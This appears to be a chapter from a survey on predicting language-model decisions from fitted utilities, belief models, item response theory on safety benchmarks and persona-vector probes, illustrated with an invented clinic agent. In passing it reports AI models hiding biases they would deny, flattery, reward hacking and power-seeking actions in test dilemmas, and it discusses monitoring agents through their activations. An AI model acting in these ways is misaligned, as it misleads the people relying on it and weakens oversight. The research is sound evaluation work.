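Feature weights depend on which features the researcher chooses. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, avoided that choice by estimating a separate value for every outcome. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

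They analysed the answers with a Thurstonian model, a method from 1920s psychology. It treats the value, or utility, of an outcome x as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). Each time the language model compares two outcomes, it behaves as if it drew a fresh value for both and picked the higher. The chance that it prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

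Φ(k) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below k. In another invented example, suppose that for the clinic's agent "the sister receives a warning" has a mean utility of 1.0, "the patient's record stays private" has a mean utility of 0.4, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.6, the square root of the summed variances is 1, and Φ(0.6) gives a 73% chance that the agent prefers the warning. With larger variances, the same difference in means would give a forecast nearer to 50%.

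The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. So Mazeika and colleagues began with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then asked about pairs whose outcomes had similar mean utilities and had so far appeared in few comparisons. They repeated this several times. For the same number of questions, utilities fitted this way predicted preferences more accurately than utilities fitted to randomly chosen pairs.

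The fitted utilities predicted held-out preferences more accurately as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. No set of fixed utilities can reproduce a cycle. A model that decided every comparison by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

Results were similar for GPT-5.1, a newer model. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked it to compare 144 descriptions of how an AI might teach, presenting each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times. The fitted utilities reproduced 92.79% of its preferences, and only 0.22% of the triples he sampled were cycles. Autenrieth measured the 92.79% on the same pairs he used to fit the utilities, but this matters less because he estimated only 288 numbers from so many comparisons. The descriptions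 probably made the task easier, because a third of them embodied a teaching principle and another third contradicted one. For example, it is easy to predict that GPT-5.1 will prefer a patient teacher to an impatient one.

A Thurstonian model is simple in form, since the same short formula covers every pair, but for 500 outcomes it has about a thousand parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. It can predict the choice between two familiar outcomes that haven't been paired before. But it has no utility for an outcome that the language model has never compared with anything, and the clinic's next message will almost certainly describe such an outcome.

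Adding structure can fill some of the gaps. For outcomes that differ only in quantity, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity, so a and b are enough to estimate the utility of any amount of the same good. They used these curves to calculate exchange rates, and found that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly, so a forecaster who relied on its description of itself could miss this bias.

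The fitted utilities predict a model's choices less reliably when it answers freely. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models gave that answer a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings, but an agent writing its own plan is closer to answering an open question than to choosing between A and B.

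### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether one number per case could account for all of a language model's answers about that case. They call this number a belief. It lies between 0 and 1 and represents how strongly the model acts as if some statement were true.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had a statement that could be true or false. In the medical cases, it was that a patient has chronic kidney disease; in the game cases, that a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf; and in the scientific cases, that one version of a survey experiment would produce a higher average result than the other. For each case, they gave each of nine models 16 prompts. In three they asked how likely the statement was, and in the other 13 they asked for a yes-or-no decision that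 depended on it, such as whether to screen the patient.

The equation for each yes-or-no decision is:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

Here z is the belief about the case, and a and b are fitted separately for each prompt. Because b must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when the log-odds of z equal −a/b, which gives the threshold at which the model switches. Suppose b is 3 and the clinic's agent tends to warn the sister once it believes the chance of violence is above 10%. The forecast probability of a warning is then 10% when the agent believes the chance of violence is 5%, and 92% when it believes the chance is 20%.

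Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred the belief from one group of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For capable models, the forecasts had a concordance (an extension of the AUC to answers that are not simply yes or no) between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

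The researchers then tried to improve on this by giving each case two hidden numbers and, in a separate test, by replacing the equation's straight line with a flexible curve. They ran both tests on all nine models in all three domains, and neither change produced a detectable gain. If these answers had more structure, a richer model of this kind had a fair chance of capturing it.

The belief also helped to predict answers to kinds of questions that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Twelve of the 13 decisions came in three framings. One told the model to act if the probability exceeded a threshold, another specified how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, and the last offered a bet. For instance, a 10% threshold, a miss that costs nine times as much as a false alarm, and a bet that wins nine points or loses one all call for the same decision. Smolin and Wilder fitted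 a version of the equation with only two numbers, shared by all prompts:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the instructed threshold)

They fitted α and β on two framings and forecast choices in the third, did the same with domains, and finally left out a domain and a framing together. For the most capable models, the AUC stayed close to 1 in all these tests. These models therefore turn beliefs into decisions in much the same way in Werewolf as they do for kidney patients. This is the best evidence that a small equation can capture something general about how a language model chooses, beyond its habits on one set of questions.

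But these are decisions under uncertainty, not moral dilemmas. The prompts usually specify how to weigh one error against another, so the model mainly has to judge how likely something is. In the clinic case, the agent may be sure that the sister is in danger and still have to decide how much secrecy matters. These results don't imply that one number would be enough to predict that decision.

The forecasts also depend on information that the clinic's manager may not have. Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's belief from its other answers about the same case, not from the facts of the case, so a forecaster who uses their method has to question the model about a case before predicting its decision. One question is often enough, since for the best models a stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. The manager could write some plausible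 messages in March, ask the agent how dangerous each patient is, and predict from its answers whether it would give a warning. For messages nobody has thought of, she would still need a way to forecast the belief.

### When the belief changes during reasoning

The same study also has a result that supports reading a model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case without giving a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written.

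They again predicted decisions from stated probabilities, and probabilities from decisions, this time after the model had written out its reasoning. The predictions were generally better, sometimes by a wide margin, when the evidence and the answers being predicted followed the same piece of reasoning. Evidence that followed a different piece of reasoning about the same case still helped, which suggests that much of the belief depends on the model and the case rather than on the particular reasoning it writes.

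For the clinic's manager in March, this variation is part of the noise ceiling, but a monitor in April may predict some of it by reading the reasoning. This matters little when the agent's belief moves between 60% and 80% and its threshold is 10%, because the reasoning then changes the belief but hardly ever the decision.

### Does the order of the options matter?

Critics of these fits often argue that language models change their answers when someone rewords a question or swaps the options. If so, the fitted numbers might describe the questionnaire and not the model.

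Mazeika and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, renamed options A and B, and placed the question after long extracts from software projects. The utilities they refitted after each change correlated highly with the originals, far more than randomly generated utilities did. This answers much of the objection for these two models, which are now old. But the utilities reflect average choices, which can stay stable while individual answers change. Rewording the request for a preference is also a less demanding test than framing the outcomes themselves differently.

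The order of the options affected some answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models default to one letter when they are indifferent but have to choose. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that always picking A counts as a 50–50 preference. The utilities then predicted held-out choices markedly better. This improvement does not prove their interpretation, since averaging would also cancel a meaningless bias towards one letter, but the distinction hardly matters for forecasting.

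An analyst who knows the order of the options can do better than averaging by including it in the regression. In Freedman and Toni's regression, β₀ captures the effect of order. It is the log-odds of choosing A when the two options are equal on every attribute. Order can decide the choice when the options are close, but it makes little difference when one is clearly better. Suppose β₀ is 0.5. If the options are equally good, the model picks a given option 62% of the time when it is A and 38% when it is B. If the attributes favour that option by 3 units of log-odds, the figures are 97% and 92%.

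Smolin and Wilder handled framing similarly. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief before acting if the prompt presented the action as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. But their answers within each framing still followed the belief, so fitting a and b separately for each framing could account for the difference. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Framing is therefore less of a problem for forecasting current systems than the older literature suggests, at least in decisions of this kind.

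A patient's message is harder to handle because it has no labelled options and its wording carries meaning. Thee Ho, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used a method that doesn't require coding features. To predict how a model would answer a yes-or-no question about its personality, he averaged its answers to the most similar questions in his records. The correlation with the model's real answers was above 0.85 for the easiest sets of questions. When he excluded nearly identical past questions, the correlation fell only slightly in those sets. When he also excluded moderately similar ones, it fell by about 0.20 on average. The models were older and the questions simple, but the pattern suggests that a forecast based on past cases should come with a measure of how closely the new case resembles them.

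### How few choices are enough

Recording 4,800 one-word choices is quick, but recording that many takes much longer when each requires an agent to work in a simulated office for an hour. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Cuhel, Za and Panos studied how seven frontier models behave in strategic games, where the best move depends on what the other players do. After analysing more than 200,000 decisions, they introduced a prediction method that needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios.

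On held-out behaviour, the method achieved an average R² (the share of the variance in behaviour that its forecasts explain) of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. At 0.51, the typical error is about 30% smaller than that of a forecaster who always predicts the average. This is a good result from so few observations, though about half of the variance remains unexplained. A direct comparison with the 60% to 90% in Smolin and Wilder's study would be unfair, because the forecaster there had the model's other answers about the same case.

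Cuhel and colleagues also found that different families of models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. This is a problem for equal-weight formulas like Dawes's, which still require the analyst to know the direction of each effect. With language models, the analyst may not know the direction until the model has made some choices. A few calibration scenarios can be enough to show whether an effect is positive or negative, even if they're too few to measure its size.

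*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports differences between developers and between generations of models. Its researchers built 38 games that others can rerun on each new release to see how behaviour has changed. Regular tests like these would make it easier to keep a fitted model up to date.

Asking the new model how it behaves would take even less effort. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared three frontier models with six smaller ones on tests of discrimination, capability, flattery and reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task). The frontier models' self-descriptions did not predict their behaviour detectably better than the smaller models' descriptions did, though the data could not rule out a small improvement. When the researchers showed the frontier models the test questions and asked for predictions,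 the predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as the frontier models' own.

This is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a stated probability is a good guide to a model's decisions, because they asked the model about a patient or a player, not about its own tendencies. The clinic's manager should therefore ask the agent how dangerous a patient seems, and use its past choices to learn how it acts on the answer.

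## Placing many models on common scales

Each equation in the previous section describes one language model, so a newly released model starts with no record. But other models have answered thousands of the same questions, and their answers are evidence about what the new one will do. Two related methods use this evidence to place every model on a shared scale. Political scientists infer a position, called an ideal point, from votes. Psychologists use an item response model to infer a trait or an ability from test answers, where an item is any question or case that the test-takers respond to.

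These methods can easily predict how a new model will respond to an item that other models have already answered. The analyst gives the new model a few such items, estimates its position on the scales, and uses that position to predict its responses to the rest. Predicting responses to a dilemma that no model has answered is much harder, because the analyst has to estimate the dilemma's properties from its features. The clinic's manager mainly faces new dilemmas of this kind, but most published tests use items that other models have already answered.

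### Position, difficulty and discrimination

The most widely used item response model for safety tests is the two-parameter logistic, or 2PL:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's position on the scale. The item's difficulty, b, is the position at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and its discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of "yes" rises around that point. In an exam "yes" means a correct answer, but a dilemma has none, so its difficulty is only how far along the scale a model must be before it tends to choose a given option.

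Suppose the scale is readiness to break a confidence to protect someone, and two models have positions 0 and 1. One item is a patient's message with an explicit threat (b = −1, a = 1) and the other is a vaguely worrying message (b = 0.5, a = 3). With these invented numbers, the chances of a warning are:

| | Explicit threat | Vague message |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 0 | 73% | 18% |
| Model at 1 | 88% | 82% |

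The two models differ by 64 percentage points on the vague message and by only 15 on the explicit threat, so the vague message is the better question to put to a third model. The usual measure of an item's value is its Fisher information, a² × P × (1 − P). For a model near 0, this is 1.34 for the vague message and 0.20 for the explicit threat. In adaptive testing, the tester asks the item with the most information at the current estimate of the model's position and updates the estimate after each answer.

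### Language models on a map of Congress

Ideal points come from a picture of voting as a choice between two places. Suppose that passing a bill would put policy at y and rejecting it would leave policy at n, and that a legislator at x dislikes each outcome in proportion to its squared distance from x. The advantage of voting yes is then:

(x − n)² − (x − y)² = 2(y − n) × (x − (y + n)/2)

If this advantage is the log-odds of a yes vote, the model is again the 2PL. The difficulty is the midpoint between the two outcomes, and the discrimination is twice the distance between them. W-NOMINATE, a standard method for mapping the US Congress, uses the same spatial setup but with a bell-shaped curve instead of squared distance.

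In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used W-NOMINATE to place 42 language models among 1,327 members of Congress. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives and asked how it would vote on 1,221 measures that had come to a floor vote since 2007. On the first dimension, which separates the parties, the models spread over nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. On the second, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights, most were liberal.

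Aldahoul and colleagues set out to describe the models' politics, not to forecast their votes, and their results suggest that a model's position on this map would be a rough guide to its next vote. They measured how much each model switched between the typical Democratic and Republican votes. Their figures imply that the median model sided with the same party on about 79% of bills, while the median member of Congress voted with their own party about 95% of the time. On Supreme Court cases, the models' figure was about 55%. The researchers point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative.

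A model's position also depends on the kind of question, so its position on one set may not predict its position on another. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on bills but among the most liberal on 46 survey questions about policy.

### Ten questions instead of hundreds

Item response models have a better record on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks with about 5,000 usable items. The items include harmful requests that a model should refuse, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

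The researchers estimated each model's position on each of the eight benchmarks, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could account for those positions. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A stricter model is better at refusing harmful requests but worse at answering harmless ones, so a single safety score would hide this trade-off.

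In each of 20 rounds, they estimated the item parameters from three quarters of the models, then used short tests to forecast the full scores of the rest. On three of the eight benchmarks, forecasts from about ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than forecasts from ten random ones. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

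Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, forecast how ten held-out models would rank on each of six benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694 produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all the items, compared with 0.73 for six random items. But on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, random items did just as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination are specific to the group of models used to estimate them. Reusing old values may therefore misplace a new kind of model.

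Both studies forecast a model's total score or rank on items that other models had already answered. This can save a developer a lot of money when testing a new release, but a forecast of the total can be accurate even when many forecasts of single answers are wrong.

### Same position, different answers

The main objection to common scales is that variance between models is different from variance between the cases a single model faces. The 77% that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report concerns differences in models' overall tendencies on eight benchmarks. Three numbers may be enough to rank models by how often they refuse without being enough to predict what one of them will do with the next request.

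In their data, 41 of the 8,911 possible pairs of models had nearly the same position on all eight benchmarks, yet the two models in such a pair typically gave different answers on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. A 40-item test could tell apart the models in the other 99.5% of pairs on at least one benchmark.

The 2PL allows for this much disagreement. If two models each have an 88% chance of refusing a request, they will disagree 21% of the time by chance. But the researchers had used the setting that makes models' answers least random. When they collected fresh answers to 500 items from 16 online services, they identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them by matching the answers to earlier ones. Much of what the 2PL treats as chance must therefore be a stable habit of the individual model. An equation fitted to that model alone might capture the habit, and someone who has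 read the model's reasoning might also recognize it.

Defenders of common scales can reply that the positions are only half of an item response model. Every item also has its own difficulty and discrimination, which account for differences between cases. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested how well this works for single answers. They put 315 prompts, most of them harmful requests, to models from five families in ten languages, using 61 combinations of model and randomness setting. They then fitted a 2PL with extra terms for the language, for each model's weaknesses in that language, and for prompts that were unusually hard in one language. Finally, they hid some of the answers and forecast whether each was safe. The AUCs were:

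| Basis of the forecast | Random answers hidden | One language hidden | One model family hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's overall safety rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The prompt's safety rate in that language | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The item response model | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

When random answers were missing, knowing the prompt helped predict them far more than knowing the model did, and the item response model improved on both. So a method with few positions can still forecast single answers well if it has good estimates for the items.

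The 0.94 probably overstates how well the method would predict a distinct new model. Most of the 61 combinations had at least one counterpart that differed only in its randomness setting, so the fitting data usually included answers from a near-copy of the model being predicted. The comparison for a hidden language also favours the method, because none of the simpler forecasts used the prompt's safety rate in the other nine languages. When a whole family was hidden, the item response model had no answers from that family to place its models on the scale, and the prompt's safety rate alone predicted better. Zhang and colleagues never hid a prompt in all ten languages at once, so they did not test the equivalent of a new dilemma.

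### Estimating a new dilemma's difficulty

To forecast a new dilemma, defenders of common scales need its difficulty before any model has answered it. Exam designers have the same problem with new questions, and *Response-free item difficulty modelling for multiple-choice items with fine-tuned transformers* (2026) describes several solutions. In one of them, the linear logistic test model of 1973, researchers code each question's features by hand and estimate a weight for each feature from the test-takers' answers. For the clinic, the difficulty of warning the sister might be:

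b = 0.5 − 1.5 × (explicit threat) + 1 × (written secrecy rule)

A new message with both features has a difficulty of 0. If the discrimination is 1, a model at position 1 has a 73% chance of giving a warning. This resembles the clinic's earlier equation, but the weights come from many models' choices, so the analyst needs only enough answers from a new model to estimate its position. However, all models share the weights, so if written rules affect the new model's choices unusually little, the forecasts will be wrong whenever a rule matters. The same paper suggests that discrimination may be especially hard to predict from a question's wording. An analyst could then have a fair idea of what most models will do in a new dilemma but little idea how they will differ.

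The values at stake can also serve as features. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, which ranks 16 values, such as privacy, care and truthfulness, by how a model chooses between them. It uses AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has two possible actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled the values behind each action. When a model chooses an action, the values behind it score a win over the values behind the other. The researchers convert these wins into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. On the chess scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning.

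In principle, such ratings can predict a model's choice in any new dilemma once someone has labelled the values on each side. Privacy ranked first or second for all the flagship models, but care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 and tenth or eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher notices a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human, and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not, as their rankings of care would suggest. Chiu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such predictions are right.

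The main test of prediction correlated models' ratings on each value with their resistance to harmful requests, using 28 models with published HarmBench scores. Six of the 16 correlations were statistically significant, ranging from 0.51 for privacy to −0.55 for sustainability. HarmBench covers misuse by criminals, which the dilemmas do not, so the ratings carry some information about new kinds of cases. But a rank correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation in rank unexplained. The test also compared models' overall safety and did not predict what any of them would do in a particular case.

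In another of their results, which looks stronger, actions associated with truthfulness were 78% less likely than other actions to involve power-seeking. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had assigned both the values and the risky behaviours to the same actions, so this finding describes the actions a model has already chosen rather than forecasting a choice.

Some preferences are so common that a forecaster could assume a new model has them. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models from different developers 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection.

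### When both too much and too little cause mistakes

In the 2PL, moving further along the scale always makes a "yes" more likely (as long as the discrimination is positive). Many tendencies don't work like this. Suppose a model must choose between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The second option has the highest average payoff (15 dollars, against 10 for the first and 5 for the third), but very cautious models and reckless models will both miss it.

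Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use this example to introduce a bilogistic model, which multiplies two logistic curves:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the model's propensity, such as its aversion to risk, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item. The constant A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the range. The researchers make the curves steeper for narrow ranges, which keeps the chance near 50% at each limit. If there is no upper limit, the second curve equals 1 and the formula reduces to the 2PL.

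GPT-4.1 estimated the limits from the wording of each item, using a written guide with levels from −3 to 3. For the gamble, the suitable range of risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. Because this procedure doesn't require anyone's answers, it works for a new item as soon as somebody has written it.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested whether these ratings improve forecasts of whether a model will answer a question correctly. They trained random forests on ratings of 18 abilities that each question requires, with and without the propensity ratings. The test covered twelve models and six existing benchmarks, none designed to measure propensities. When the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, the propensity ratings raised the AUC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When the test questions came from a benchmark left out of training, the AUC rose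 by 0.019, with gains for ten of the twelve models (p = 0.007).

This tests forecasts of single answers to unseen items, and the ratings helped most on unfamiliar material. But the gain is small, and because the forests used only ratings of the questions, the result doesn't show that measuring a model's own propensity helps. The forests also forecast whether an answer would be correct, rather than which of several defensible options a model would choose. To apply them to the clinic's dilemma, somebody would first have to decide which option counts as success.

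*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, with 8,376 items. The team has not yet measured any AI system with the battery, but they have checked the ratings. GPT-4o wrote each item to suit a particular range, and GPT-5.1 then estimated the range from the wording. It matched both limits exactly on 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. In a 2PL with a discrimination of 1, a one-level error in difficulty turns a 50% forecast into 27% or 73%.

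Researchers could use these items to run the test missing from this work. They would hide all models' answers to some items, estimate those items' limits from their wording, place a new model using its answers to the other items, and predict its choices on the hidden ones. The same test on dilemmas would closely resemble the manager's problem in March.

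## Persona vectors: predicting behaviour from traits in the activations

All the forecasts so far start from answers that models have already given, so it is hard to forecast choices in a dilemma that no model has answered. Anyone who can run the model on their own computers can also use its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes for each word or piece of a word in a text at each of its layers, the successive stages of its processing. The activations for a new dilemma are available before the model has written anything. If some of them track traits such as altruism or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), they may help to predict what the model will do.

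### How to build a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that tracks a character trait. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), an Anthropic-led paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. They built vectors for "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They used these vectors to predict and steer behaviour, watch for drift in deployed models, and filter out training data that would give a model an unwanted trait.

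Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, follow the same recipe for ordinary personality traits. A strong language model turns a description of the trait into five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions), in which one prompt calls for the trait and the other suppresses it. It also writes forty questions that give the trait a chance to show, half for building the vector and half for checking it. The model under study answers under both kinds of prompt, and another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers then average the activations within each group of answers and subtract:

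v = (mean activation of answers that show the trait) − (mean activation of answers that suppress it)

Each layer has its own vector, and they keep the one from the layer that works best.

### A forecast before the first word

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an analyst builds a vector for protectiveness in the clinic's agent. Protective answers have a mean activation of (5, 4) and unprotective ones (2, 0), so the vector is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. The agent then processes the message about the sister, and its activation at the end of the message is (4, 1). The projection of this activation onto the vector is:

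s = (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 3.2

The protective answers project to 6.2 and the unprotective ones to 1.2, so the agent is 40% of the way from unprotective to protective. The analyst can turn this into a probability by recording s for earlier dilemmas and fitting a logistic regression to the agent's choices. If the fitted log-odds of a warning were −4 + s, the forecast probability of a warning would be 31%. An activation of (8, −2) would give the same forecast, because differences at right angles to the vector don't change the projection.

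Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a forecast of this kind into a tool for people who design their own chatbots. Before any conversation begins, the tool takes the activation at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the user's system prompt in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and projects it onto vectors for eight traits. To check the scores, they had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, asking for the trait at levels from 1 to 5. The scores followed the requested level closely for five traits, including empathy and toxicity (R² from 0.73 to 0.90), but only weakly for hallucination (0.34). This shows that the activations reflect what a prompt asks for, but not that the chatbot then behaves that way. Shorter prompts also scored higher than longer ones with the same meaning.

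Karny and colleagues also asked eighty participants to write a prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict its traits. The predictions differed systematically from the persona scores on 11 of 15 traits. The researchers interpret this as human misjudgement, but they used the persona scores as the right answers, so the vectors may have been wrong instead.

### From activations to later behaviour

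*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with what models did next. The researchers built vectors for 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon, and defined an axis from the average role to the model's default assistant character. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play a role and answer an unrelated question, then asked them a harmful one. The further the first answer's activations were from the assistant end, the more often the next answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position on the axis therefore explained between 15% and 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful answers, with each rate measured over 440 questions. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

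Much of this information may be available without reading the activations. In longer simulated conversations, a numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the reply fell on the axis. Messages disclosing emotional distress were among those that moved models away from the assistant persona, which could matter for an agent that reads patients' mail.

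The best evidence about choices comes from a vector built differently. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to choose between pairs of tasks and fitted utilities to their choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had. They then trained a small model, called a probe, to predict each task's utility from the activation at the end of its description. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. On topics left out of the training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

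In principle, an analyst could use such a probe to estimate the utilities of the outcomes in a new dilemma, which a Thurstonian model can't do. Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on a text summary from a separate model, and it predicted less well, especially on unfamiliar topics. The activations therefore contained information about the model's preferences that the wording alone did not. However, the tasks ranged from maths problems to harmful requests, and predicting that a model will prefer the maths is easier than predicting how it will choose between two defensible options.

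Predicting a choice from a projection also has limited practical value, because anyone who can run the model far enough to obtain its activations can usually let it finish and see what it chooses. A projection is most useful when finishing takes a lot of time or compute, for example when an agent works for an hour on each case, or when somebody may need to stop the agent before it acts.

### Steering a trait is a different test

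Much of the research on persona vectors concerns steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas. In the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. This shows that steering changes the choice, but not that the projection in an unsteered model predicts how much it will give. Sun and Zhang also found that prompts encouraging altruism raised the projection, but they measured it using activations from finished answers. The model had already chosen by then, so the projection has the same problem as an explanation that leaks the answer.

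Steering with their forgiveness vector made the answers sound more forgiving in every game, according to the model that scored them. But in a game where the other player had previously betrayed the steered model, its choices became less forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent cautious sums of around $30. Researchers build these vectors from scored answers, so a vector may predict how a model talks about a trait better than how it acts.

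Steering can also fail where prediction works. Gilg and colleagues could steer Gemma's chance of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%, but steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) derived directions for five standard personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. The directions cleanly separated adjectives for each trait from their opposites, and steering changed which self-descriptions the model picked, but it had no observable effect once the prompt described a character. A vector's failure to steer a model is therefore not a good reason to reject it for forecasting.

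### Measuring traits and forecasting how they shift

Persona vectors can also replace personality questionnaires. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) uses a method similar to the toy calculation, in which the agent was 40% of the way along the vector. If protective answers score 90 on average and unprotective ones 10, the agent's trait score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. Ma and colleagues report that such scores change much less than questionnaire results when the prompts change. This stability helps because a score that depends on the wording can't reliably predict choices, but they did not test whether their scores do predict them.

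*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested how training a model to show one trait affects its other traits, using 24 traits in three models. Some of the results would be hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

When the training used example answers, the best forecast of these side effects came from doing the same training on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to show the trait and measuring how its other traits changed gave 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, forecasting from a description of the experiment, reached about 0.35. Hunter and colleagues did not include persona vectors among the six approaches they compared, so the results neither support nor undermine the 2025 work. They do provide a baseline for persona vectors to beat,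 since the forecast that reached 0.58 needs no activations.

### A single axis of approval

All these vectors depend on someone choosing a trait or a set of tasks. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, instead looked for the direction along which the activations varied most. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. The main direction explained 26% of the variance in the activations and correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. It also ranked true and false claims about the alphabet in almost the same order as a direction derived from those claims. They found a similar axis in all eight open models they tested, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Gilg and colleagues' preference vector also separates true statements from false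 ones, although its training data contained only choices between tasks.

If a single axis represents how far a model approves of anything, a very simple forecast could score each option on that axis and predict the higher one. But the 0.89 does not measure how well this would predict held-out cases. Lu, Song and Wang balanced the statements between those the model supported and those it opposed, which probably made approval the largest source of variation. They also took the activations from the last position before the answer, when the model may already have chosen one. Researchers use probes for specific decisions to study the separate question of whether models choose an answer before they reason.

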